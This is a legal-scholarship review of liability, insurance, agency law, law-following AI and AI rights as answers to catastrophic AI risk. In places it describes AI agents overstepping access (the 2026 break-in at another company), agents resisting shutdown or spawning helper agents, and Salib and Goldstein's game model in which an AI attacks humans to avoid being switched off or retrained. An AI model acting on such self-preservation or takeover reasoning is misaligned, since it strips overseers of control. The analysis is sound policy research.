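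Jury errors are also a bigger problem in this case. Weil expects awards that are too high to balance awards that are too low, but a court cannot collect more than the developer has. An excessive award therefore costs the company no more than bankruptcy, while a low one still saves it money, so on average the developer would pay too little.

Weil's answer is compulsory insurance. An insurer covering the whole $10.1 billion would expect to pay out $101 million on average, so it would charge at least that. A company with $5 billion could afford the premium, and it would pay before the release, whether or not an accident followed. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, a company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay, so it would not buy such a policy voluntarily. The paper also reports that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence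 that companies with too few assets take less care, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

Under Weil's scheme, a regulator would decide how much cover each system needed, based on its dangerous abilities. The developer could release the system once it had found an insurer or raised enough capital itself. This would also give someone more cautious a say in the release when executives don't believe in the danger. Weil mentions Meta, where Yann LeCun had dismissed fears of extinction.

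The example already requires about the largest policy that Weil thinks insurers now sell. If the catastrophe were twice as likely, the punitive damages would be $20 billion and the developer might find no insurer. That is the right result if the system is too dangerous to release. But insurers may refuse because they can't estimate the risk, and then the insurance requirement would keep safe systems off the market too. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers usually insist on a cap, and that some scholars think insurers' influence over the companies they insure is often overstated. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers cover punitive damages, so their legislatures would have to change that rule.

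Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, instead proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each training run above a certain size, equal to the expected harm that no private insurer could cover. In the example, the developer would pay $100 million in advance, whether or not it had already caused a smaller accident. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks in a regular survey and be paid more for answers that proved more common than the other experts had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. The survey cannot correct a mistake that nearly all the experts share, a serious limitation when no AI catastrophe has ever happened.

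Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as a precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited nuclear plant owners' liability for an accident and required them to buy insurance up to that limit. Trout considers the arrangement a success, although the government based the price of its own additional cover on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. Weil thinks a limit on liability is a poor fit for AI. In Weil's view, the public can reasonably take on the remaining risk from nuclear plants because regulators know how to make them safe, but nobody can write equivalent rules for AI.

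"Shared residual liability", a proposal described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) and in Lawfare, would make each leading AI company pay part of the cost of its competitors' catastrophic failures, giving it a financial reason to share its safety tools. Ten companies with $5 billion each could pay only $50 billion in total, so the scheme would help with a very large accident but not with a $100 trillion catastrophe.

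### Obstacles in existing law

Punitive damages ordinarily require malice or recklessness, and a company that is strictly liable may not even have been careless. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages may exceed compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The worked example requires punitive damages of 100 times the compensation, and the clinical trial requires 200 times.

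Weil finds support in an older economic argument by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that punitive damages should make up for the times a wrongdoer escapes paying. If only one victim in ten sues, the company should pay ten times the harm, whether or not it was reckless. Courts did not adopt this idea, and Weil told AXRP that he would not count on them to listen to him when they had ignored two much more prestigious scholars. Many judges and scholars think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and it is hard to disapprove strongly of a company that was careful.

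He therefore places more hope in legislatures. A state could drop the recklessness requirement by statute, which would warn companies in advance and might partly answer the constitutional objection. But the statute would not necessarily make an award of 100 times the compensation constitutional. The Supreme Court would probably still have to accept a new reason for punishing companies, and Trout lists this novelty first among the proposal's weaknesses.

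### Van der Merwe and colleagues against Weil

In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should have a useful but "subsidiary" role. It already covers AI developers, whereas the United States had hardly any regulation of frontier AI. In one of their examples, a model creates a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. A developer that had failed to contain it properly might well be liable under existing law. Courts are also harder for an industry to influence than a single agency, and they can judge each accident after it happens. But if van der Merwe and colleagues had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation. Weil replied in August that liability should be the centre of AI policy, with regulation to fill its gaps.

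The first disagreement is about very large harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise the judgment-proof problem and add that judges sometimes limit enormous liability because they consider it unfair. Weil accepts this as a description of current law, but thinks punitive damages and insurance would solve the problem. The example of the $5 billion developer shows that punitive damages alone would not, so his case depends heavily on insurance. A regulator would have to set the amount of cover for each system, and Weil himself calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

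The two sides also disagree about who knows enough to act. Weil argues that a regulator must estimate both the size of the risk and which precautions are worth requiring, while a jury needs to estimate only the size of the risk, and does so after an accident has revealed something about the system. Liability therefore has an advantage where safety methods are changing quickly, since a company can use whatever works best. However, the developer has to act before the accident, so the threat of damages works only if the developer can predict what a future jury will decide, and experts' estimates of the risk differ enormously. If the chance of catastrophe in the worked example were 1 in 10 million, the punitive damages would be $1 billion. At 1 in 100,000, they would be $100 billion. A regulator can require a secure test environment without deciding which estimate is right.

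Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry about overconfidence. The companies most eager to release a model will tend to be those that think it safest, and some of them will have misjudged it. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that expects no accident. Weil relies on insurers to correct such mistakes. In response to the complaint that lawsuits take years, he asks legislatures to set the rules in advance, since companies respond to the liability they expect.

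Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability would discourage useful innovation, because developers pay for the harm they cause but receive only part of the benefit. Weil would subsidise the benefits directly, and sees no reason to let companies impose risks on other people as an indirect subsidy. His argument holds if governments provide suitable subsidies, but a state court that adopts strict liability cannot provide them.

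An economic model by Chen et al. supports part of each position. They find that making companies pay damages that exceed the harm from ordinary accidents can improve social welfare by discouraging them from giving AI too much autonomy. But when companies can do research aimed specifically at reducing extreme risks, liability cannot produce the ideal result, and regulation limiting those risks can do better.

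Van der Merwe and colleagues disagree with Weil less than the titles of their papers suggest. They want more research on strict liability and compulsory insurance, and Weil accepts that some dangers need regulation. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI responded by releasing a dangerous system too quickly, no court would hold Meta liable for the resulting accident. Private companies may also be unable to protect their models from foreign governments' hackers, however much they would have to pay after a theft.

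### Fewer warnings but the same danger

Weil's plan depends on small accidents that warn of large ones. If a system is likely to behave well until it causes a catastrophe, there will be no earlier lawsuit in which a court could charge for the risk. Weil admits this but thinks such a case is unlikely, because a dangerous system may have narrow goals or may try to take control too early and fail. The incidents of July 2026 support him to some extent, since AI agents broke into another company's computers without causing a disaster.

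Companies might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula is meant to discourage this. If the developer in the worked example reduced the chance of the small accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and left the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the punitive damages would rise from $10 billion to $1 trillion, and its expected punitive payment would stay at $100 million. But a developer with $5 billion can't pay $1 trillion, and no insurer would sell it a policy that large. Its expected payment would fall from $50 million to $500,000, and the world would have less warning of a catastrophe. If the developer eliminated the small accident, it would owe no punitive damages, even if it had unlimited money.

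The weight on EP does not prevent this, because it only divides the charge among the accidents that remain possible. It is most useful when a system can fail in many ways and the company cannot suppress them all. Trout doubts that courts could find accidents closely enough related to the catastrophe, and suspects that companies would find it less risky to spend money on good lawyers than on safety.

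A company might also avoid looking for dangers, because under a negligence rule an internal report about a risk can help victims prove that the company knew about it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require such investigations, treat them as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Strict liability would reduce this problem for ordinary damages, because victims would no longer need to prove what the company knew. Weil's punitive damages bring the problem back, since N depends on what the developer knew or should have known, and a worrying test result could add billions to the award.

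Ramakrishnan considers this a defect that no change in liability rules can adequately fix. Society depends on AI companies to discover new dangers, and liability gives them a reason not to look, so Ramakrishnan calls liability "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" and concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are investigating the risks. This is a strong argument against relying on liability alone, but a weaker one against combining it with compulsory testing, which Weil does not oppose.

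### Frazier, Lyons and new liability rules

Kevin Frazier, who later proposed rules that would take effect only once compliance could be automated, opposed state liability laws in June 2025. A federal judge had just allowed a mother to proceed with a lawsuit over the suicide of her son, who had become attached to a chatbot. Frazier (2025), in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, considers such suits justified but doubts that judges and state officials know enough to set rules for the industry. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending, most of them in the states. He argued that large companies could afford lawyers to handle many different laws while small ones could not, and that companies of any size might produce paperwork instead of safer systems. He wanted Congress to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and the House of Representatives had just passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI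 laws.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that disagreement about AI was a reason to prefer liability. A licensing law requires legislators to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. Under liability, a company that expects no harm can go ahead and will owe nothing if it is right. Strict liability also prescribes no procedures that could differ from state to state. Weil had helped design a Rhode Island bill that was among those Frazier criticised. He argued that the moratorium would leave the public with no protection if Congress then did nothing, and that Congress's record on technology made this likely. The Senate removed the moratorium a few weeks later.

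Weil's reply works well for ordinary damages, which depend on an injury that has already happened, but less well for the punitive damages central to his plan for catastrophe, because a jury has to estimate the risk that experts disagree about. States could also differ over who is liable, how much insurance to require and whether to allow punitive damages. A company could then owe $10 billion in one state and nothing in another for the same kind of accident. Weil concedes there is a case for a single federal rule, provided it is a liability rule.

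In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Lyons (2025) objects to any separate rules for AI. Lyons argues that an applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a prejudiced manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm, so the same law should apply. In Lyons's view, special rules would also discourage companies from using AI even where it might be fairer than people, and would favour large companies that can pay for audits and lawyers. Lyons writes about discrimination laws, such as Colorado's, and does not discuss catastrophe.

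The objection applies only partly to Weil. A court that extended the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to AI would be applying a general principle. Punitive damages for careful companies are harder to reconcile with the objection. If courts allowed them for every defendant, they would change all of tort law, as Trout warns, and if a legislature allowed them only for AI, it would create the kind of special rule Lyons opposes. Weil's best answer is that the reason for these damages applies equally outside AI, for example to a laboratory whose experiments might start a pandemic it could never pay for.

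*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) suggests nearly the opposite of Weil's approach. AI companies could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government supervises, and in return they could not be sued in tort when customers misused their models. This would give companies a strong reason to accept outside inspection. But van der Merwe and colleagues had warned that such protection gives a company less reason to do more than the certificate requires. And a customer who misused a model to build a weapon might cause the kind of harm that Weil wants companies to pay for.

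### The RAND study and the American Law Institute

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, is a 65-page primer for AI developers and policymakers. Its subject is close to Weil's, but it mainly explains the liability that developers already face. It describes the basic features of American tort law, what they mean for a developer whose model causes or helps someone cause large-scale harm, and how a developer might reduce its exposure. A year later, participants in a RAND discussion proposed six tools, including courts, rules for particular industries and legal protection for companies that meet set standards, according to *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

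The American Law Institute's project could have more influence on judges. Its two Reporters are Ramakrishnan and New York University's Mark Geistfeld. Geistfeld explained when the project began that they were writing Principles because there were too few court decisions on AI to restate. The Institute lists Ryan Calo, several judges, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the Advisers.

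The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project concentrates on bodily injury and property damage. An AI catastrophe would cause both, so the project's general principles could apply to one. But its public description does not mention catastrophic risk, damages beyond what a company could pay, or punitive damages for disasters that did not happen. It lists more general difficulties, such as opaque decisions and the division of responsibility among the many companies that contribute to one system.

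According to the American Law Institute, the project's latest known draft is a Preliminary Draft for a meeting of its Advisers and member consultants in Philadelphia on 30 October 2026, which follows an online meeting in June. Only members and project participants can read the drafts, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them deals with catastrophe. Given Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence, the final text seems unlikely to adopt Weil's proposal. Until the institute's Council and members approve that text, judges hearing the first lawsuits over runaway AI agents will have to decide them without it.

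## From 2024: agency law and AI systems that act on their own

The tort proposals treat an AI system mainly as a dangerous thing that a company makes and releases. From 2024, more scholars treated it as something that acts for somebody, because developers had begun to turn chatbots into programs that carry out tasks. In January 2025, OpenAI released its first such agent, Operator, which typed and clicked in a web browser to order groceries and book flights. Kolt (2025) observes in *Governing AI Agents* that a chatbot can explain how to run a phishing campaign, whereas an agent can run one.

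Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't cover which goods the agent may sell, what it may tell customers or whether it may hire help. People have given one another vague jobs like this for centuries, and agency law includes the rules courts developed for the resulting disputes. The March 2024 research agenda had already compared alignment with the principal-agent problem, but few writers had tried to apply agency law to agents built on language models.

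### Consent, control and loyalty

The standard American definition of agency is in a Restatement that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under that definition, the principal and the agent must both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

Consent is the hardest requirement for an AI agent to meet, because the agent starts work when somebody runs it and has no legal power to accept or refuse a job. The Restatement also requires both parties to be persons, meaning people, organisations, governments or other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. Under one of its comments, a computer program cannot be an agent "at present" and is only an instrument of whoever uses it. Kolt notes that "at present" leaves room for change, and that the comment cites only one article in support, although several scholars had argued the opposite.

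It is easier to accept that an AI agent acts on a user's behalf, though the company that built it may want it to favour the company's own products. Control is a matter of degree. A user can instruct the agent and stop it, but it may complete thousands of transactions before the user checks on it. Principals never control human agents completely either, so some scholars think the case for applying agency law grows stronger as programs become more independent. Simon Chesterman thinks the doctrine stops being useful when programs gain that independence, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority.

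Agents owe their principals obedience, which means following lawful instructions, interpreting vague ones reasonably and staying within their authority. They also owe loyalty, so they may not profit secretly from the principal's business, help the other side of a deal or exploit confidential information. They must tell the principal important facts that they know. AI agents can follow instructions, and in early 2025 Kolt found only limited evidence of them pursuing interests of their own. But an AI agent can hand a user's secrets to its developer as training data. Researchers cannot reliably establish what an AI system "knows", so a court would struggle to decide what it should have disclosed. An AI agent that breached a duty would also have no money to pay damages.

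The principal's liability matters most to injured strangers. Suppose again that an AI agent shuts down a hospital group's network and sixty patients die. Under the Restatement, a principal must pay for wrongs it authorised or later approved, and for harm caused by its carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. The families would prefer *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes even a careful employer pay for its employees' wrongs, because they would not have to prove the company was at fault. But liability for an agent's wrongs usually depends on how much control the principal had. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warns that a company could then avoid liability by failing to control its program.

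### Ayres and Balkin on agents without intentions

Many legal wrongs require a particular state of mind. For example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a program has no intentions, a company might escape liability by giving it work that an employee could not lawfully have done. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two ways to prevent this. One is for courts to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to hold the people who design, maintain or use the program liable if they fail to take reasonable care, even where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human who did the same thing.

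This rule would be stricter for people who use AI than for people who act themselves. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by asking why the law considers state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker understood the threatening effect of the words, because fear of prosecution might otherwise deter people from lawful speech. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

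They describe three ways people can be liable. A principal is responsible for what a program does on its behalf, including the contracts it forms. Connecticut law already allows electronic agents to form contracts without human review. People can also be liable for training or supervising a program badly, and for offering others a program that a reasonable person would expect to cause harm.

Ayres and Balkin give a defamation example in which a user asks a chatbot to list someone's crimes, and it invents several. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product, not to a careless journalist. Its designers should have tested it, filtered its answers and warned users. If one company trained the model, another adjusted it and a third sold access, each company's duty would depend on its role. A user who published the list without checking it could be liable too.

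The approach fits easily into existing law because it gives the AI no legal status. In the hospital case, nobody would need to ask what the software intended. But the families would still have to show what reasonable care required, the difficulty that led Weil to propose strict liability. Ayres and Balkin list strict liability among the possible objective standards, but their general principle does not determine when courts should use it.

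An AI agent may also behave far worse than the person who gave it the task. If a shop owner tells an agent to collect overdue bills and it blackmails the customers, the owner may have been only slightly careless, if at all. Treating the owner as a blackmailer seems unjust, but treating the blackmail as a minor lapse in supervision seems inadequate.

Ayres and Balkin limit their claim about intentions to the AI agents of 2024. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) point to experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. On their account, treating the conduct this way doesn't make the system a legal person, and a court can still assign the conduct to the people and companies behind it.

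### Kolt on rewards, supervision and punishment

Kolt uses agency law and economics to explain why AI agents are hard to govern, without asking courts to apply agency law to them directly. Principals usually influence human agents by rewarding, watching and punishing them. Kolt finds serious problems with all three methods when the agent is a program.

A developer could train an AI agent to value its own wealth, so that commissions or company shares would motivate it, but Oliver points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, for example when a customer service program is asked an unfamiliar question and misstates the company's policy. A bonus wouldn't prevent such mistakes. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes this explanation look incomplete, because those agents were competent enough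 to enter another company's systems and the problem was how they used that competence.

Clients already struggle to supervise experts who know more than they do. An AI agent can also act too quickly for anyone to follow, and in ways nobody expects. Requiring a person to approve every step would remove most of the benefit of using the agent. Other AI systems could supervise it, but they might have the same weaknesses, and people might trust the arrangement too much. AI agents are easier to supervise than employees in one way, because developers can make them record everything they do. Researchers can also build a deceptive agent to test whether their safeguards catch it.

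Punishment is the weakest of the three, because a program does not by default fear fines, prison or disgrace. An agent trained to value its freedom might resist being switched off. Shutting it down may also not be enough, because it may have created other agents to help it, as the early agent AutoGPT could. The law generally lets human agents appoint helpers only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. Kolt thinks a similar rule might suit AI agents but would not solve the wider problems that arise when programs create other programs.

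Kolt therefore recommends labels that identify AI agents, logs of their activity and better access for outside auditors. Liability should fall on those who could have prevented the harm and can afford to repair it. In the hospital case, the software company would probably be liable, unless the hospital group had changed the agent or ignored warnings.

Kolt also wants AI agents to serve a wider range of interests than their users'. This fits awkwardly with the duty of loyalty, and Kolt cites a warning by Lina Khan and David Pozen that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction". A shopping agent cannot get its user the lowest price and also protect the seller's income, and Kolt leaves open who should choose between them. The analysis also mostly covers the common law, the judge-made tradition of countries such as the United States and Britain. *Towards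 Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, criticises this literature for leaving out civil law, international law, and religious and customary law.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Kolt worries about agents that fail their principals, but agents that obey unlawful orders can be just as dangerous. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues are especially concerned about governments using such agents. An official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent built only to obey would have neither reason. The article calls these agents "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed largely by them would be more prone to tyranny. Lawsuits afterwards would offer limited protection, because legal immunities often shield officials and the state.

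They propose requiring AI agents in high-stakes settings to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order and would not use illegal means to carry out a legal one. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few laws into computer code, which works badly for a phrase such as "reasonable care". Language models can read the laws as legislators wrote them. On law school exams, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned at most a B in 2022, while the company's later model o3 earned several A+ grades, according to the workshop proceedings that Lawfare published.

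O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents themselves. At present, the law gives its commands to people, even when it regulates a corporation or protects an animal. They would make an AI agent a "legal actor", which has duties but is not a legal person with rights. This is a larger change than Ayres and Balkin propose. It would give designers a standard for the agent's behaviour, including behaviour no human intended. It also avoids much of the problem Kolt identifies with punishment, because the agent would obey the law by design rather than from fear of a penalty.

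O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that developers design AI agents to follow the law rather than moral values, because elected legislatures make much of the law, its sources are easier to identify, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. They present the proposal as a supplement to liability.

The most serious difficulty is that developers who cannot reliably make an AI system do what they intend cannot reliably make it obey the law either. The proposal is therefore stronger against a dictator with obedient machines than against machines that nobody controls. It also depends on the quality of the law. A ruler who could rewrite the criminal code could change what the agents must refuse, although constitutional limits might slow this down. An agent could also obey every existing law and still do harm that no legislature had foreseen.

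### The Cambridge workshop of August 2025

LawAI's workshop on law-following AI ran from 6 to 8 August 2025 and brought together scholars of law, computer science and related subjects. The proceedings list thirty-two authors, including Arbel, Frazier and Salib, along with Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis, who had each compared AI systems with employees. Participants are reported to have generally found the proposal worthwhile. This is weak evidence in its favour because LawAI's own researchers had helped to write it, and the detailed criticisms are more informative.

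Few participants disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials. Participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that lawyers and trustees owe, which is a reason to impose such duties on the companies that provide chatbots, or perhaps on the chatbots themselves. The organisers also asked participants how to judge a state of mind. For humans, half wanted to look for the person's actual mental state, and half preferred whichever description best explained the person's behaviour. For AI systems, most favoured some version of the second approach, though many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI at all.

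Legal scholars disagreed about whether liability would be enough to control private companies. Some thought courts could adapt *respondeat superior* or the law of corporate liability. Others doubted that liability would be enough, because insurers would pay many of the claims. Companies would then become more careful only if insurers priced the risk accurately or helped to reduce it. Insurance does not seem to have done much for cybersecurity, which is perhaps the closest comparison.

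Some critics of the "legal actor" idea feared that it would draw attention away from developers. Others thought that duties could not work without rights, since a court that tries an AI agent fairly may have to let it have a lawyer, raise a defence and appeal. The proceedings accept the second criticism but suggest that AI agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons.

The proceedings barely address whose law an agent should follow, beyond noting that law varies by jurisdiction, which also limits what a test of an AI system's legal reasoning can show. An agent that works for a Texan company, runs on a server in Ireland and negotiates with a French supplier may face three sets of rules, and they may conflict. One session discussed the international law of war, which applies across borders, but its rules are hard to turn into instructions. For example, an attack must not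 cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, but there is no agreed way to calculate that advantage. An autonomous weapon that interpreted the rule too cautiously might refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger allied soldiers.

Participants suggested that when the law is unclear, an agent could predict what a court would decide and act accordingly, although people would also need to see its reasons. Designers would have to choose whether the agent followed a statute's literal words or its purpose, and how strictly it obeyed. The proceedings conclude that, for many laws, an agent probably should not obey perfectly, because people resent perfect enforcement even of traffic rules they support. Automatic obedience could also give unexpected force to rules that officials rarely enforce.

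Many unclear laws depend on what a reasonable person would do. The workshop discussed a study in which jurors judging negligence gave more weight to whether a precaution was common than to its cost or effectiveness. Language models showed the same tendency. This suggests that a model can imitate jurors' judgments, but some workshop participants thought human behaviour too low a standard for machines that may outperform people. Under one proposal, an AI system would count as unreasonable if it injured people more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same activity. A bill in Rhode Island also compares AI conduct with human conduct.

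An AI agent's caution could be illegal. If the agent learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, it might refuse a man's request and grant the same request from a woman. It would then resemble the hiring software that Barocas and Selbst studied, which discriminated without anyone having programmed it to.

### Salib and Goldstein on rights for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, considers AI systems that have their own goals and can plan against people who want to stop them. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They would prefer the law to delay such systems until developers can make them safe, but they doubt a ban would work worldwide. They focus on systems of moderate power, which people cannot reliably switch off but which could not defeat humanity without significant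 losses.

In their model, an attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, that includes switching the AI off or retraining it. Each side can attack or leave the other alone, with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

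If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by staying peaceful. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The model is based on the assumptions that attacks cause losses but can still benefit the attacker, and that striking first is an advantage.

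The threat of legal punishment does not deter the AI, because it already expects humans to harm it as much as they can. This is a problem for any law that relies on deterrence, but less so for O'Keefe and colleagues, who rely on how the AI is designed.

A right not to be switched off might help a little. Suppose humans still make the AI work for them but the law limits how badly they treat it, so that it gets 1,500 by obeying and they get 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000. But this peace is fragile, because if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share. The AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would honor the right, because the more generous it is, the more they give up.

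Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them, as corporations can. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and both sides would gain. A court could enforce such a bargain, but it couldn't enforce a treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because no court could punish the side that won a war.

In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent:

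| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI keeps trading | AI 0; humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

With these rights, each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but still does best to attack if it expects an attack, so the AI must believe that humans will keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein would grant rights early, before AI systems become dangerous, partly to establish that trust. They also cite evidence from human conflicts that trade can promote peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and in an experiment, Israelis randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

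Salib and Goldstein leave discounting, which means valuing later gains less than immediate ones, out of their arithmetic. They write that including it would generally just require more trades, but that is true only if the discount stays below 0.06 percent per trade. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, and attacking for 5,000 remains better. The same limit applies to the chance, after each trade, that the AI will no longer need people.

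Whether an AI system would still need people depends on what it lacks. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI system short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its machines while it used the chips for something more valuable. If it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take their supply. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and accept that rights would not restrain a system strong enough to win a conflict with people with almost no loss to itself.

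Rights could also help an AI system become that strong, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would make the other rights conditional on duties such as reporting how the systems use computing power. They argue that for a moderately powerful system, the worst result of granting rights is usually a delayed conflict. But if the AI used the delay to become unbeatable, humans would have lost their chance to win. The model also treats humanity as one player, whereas a single government or company could attack while everyone else was trading.

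Kolt's analysis helps show what the proposal would change. If an AI system owned property, a court could take that property away, so fines might begin to work. But the system would also have interests that may conflict with those of the person it works for. Salib and Goldstein can accept this drawback because they assume the conflict already exists. Some participants at the Cambridge workshop proposed similar rights, which the proceedings treat as a possible alternative if law-following AI is not ready in time.

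### Legal personhood as a shield for companies

Lawyers have worried for decades that companies would blame their machines. In 1996 Curtis Karnow described a powerful temptation to treat intelligent programs as independent legal entities and absolve the humans involved. In the hospital case, at $10 million for each life, the sixty deaths would cost $600 million. If the law made the AI agent a legal person with $1 million in the bank and held it alone responsible, each family would receive less than $17,000, and the company would pay $1 million instead of $600 million.

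The danger comes from releasing the company from liability, and a legislature could give the agent some legal status without doing that. O'Keefe and colleagues would leave the families free to sue the company, but its lawyers could point to the agent's separate duties and argue that the agent, not the company, had broken the law. Blaming the agent would be more plausible if it owned property of the kind Salib and Goldstein propose, since it could then pay something. A statute that creates any such status should therefore state that the company remains liable.

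Gervais and Nay think assigning an AI system's conduct to people achieves the practical aims of legal personhood without making the system a legal person. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders, whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without any identifiable human in that role, and giving the agent legal status would not put one there.

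This weakens Salib and Goldstein's comparison with corporations, whose directors can go to prison. There is little reason to grant legal status to an AI agent that a company can still switch off when the company can answer for what the agent does. But Salib and Goldstein's argument is about systems that nobody can reliably switch off, and prosecuting a director would not stop such a system.

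## 2023 to 2025: scholars and the first bills on catastrophic AI risk

### Rhode Island's liability bills

Agency law concerns who should pay when a program does something that would be wrongful if a person did it. In January 2025, three members of Rhode Island's House of Representatives introduced H5224, a bill that would usually make the program's developer pay. Senator Victoria Gu, who chaired a new Senate committee on AI, introduced a companion bill, S0358, in February.

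The text of H5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), makes the developer strictly liable if two conditions are met:

- The model injures someone who is not its user, through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it.
- Neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

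The bill excludes defamation. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and expensive modified versions of them. It defines these models in almost the same words as SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed four months earlier.

For torts that depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew, the jury would ask whether a person who acted as the AI did, in similar circumstances, would have had the necessary state of mind. If so, the court would presume that the AI had it too, unless the developer persuaded the jury otherwise. The developer could not argue that machines have no mental states. Suppose again that a shop owner's AI agent blackmails customers who owe money. If the owner could not have foreseen this, the developer would be liable for blackmail, and nobody would need to treat the owner as a blackmailer. Ayres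 and Balkin had suggested a similar presumption in 2024, but that alone does not show that the sponsors took it from them.

The developer would have two defences against strict liability. The first would apply if the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The second would apply if the model merely performed worse than its user expected, in a way that would not be wrongful in a person. For example, a diagnostic program might miss a tumour that a careful doctor would also have missed.

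In the hospital case, the user was the hospital group, not the patients. The families would have to show that a human technician doing what the agent did would have been careless, which should not be difficult. They would not have to find any mistake in how the developer trained or tested the model. But if the software company had built its agent on another company's model, the families would have to sue the company that trained the model, and they would lose if the software company could have anticipated the shutdown.

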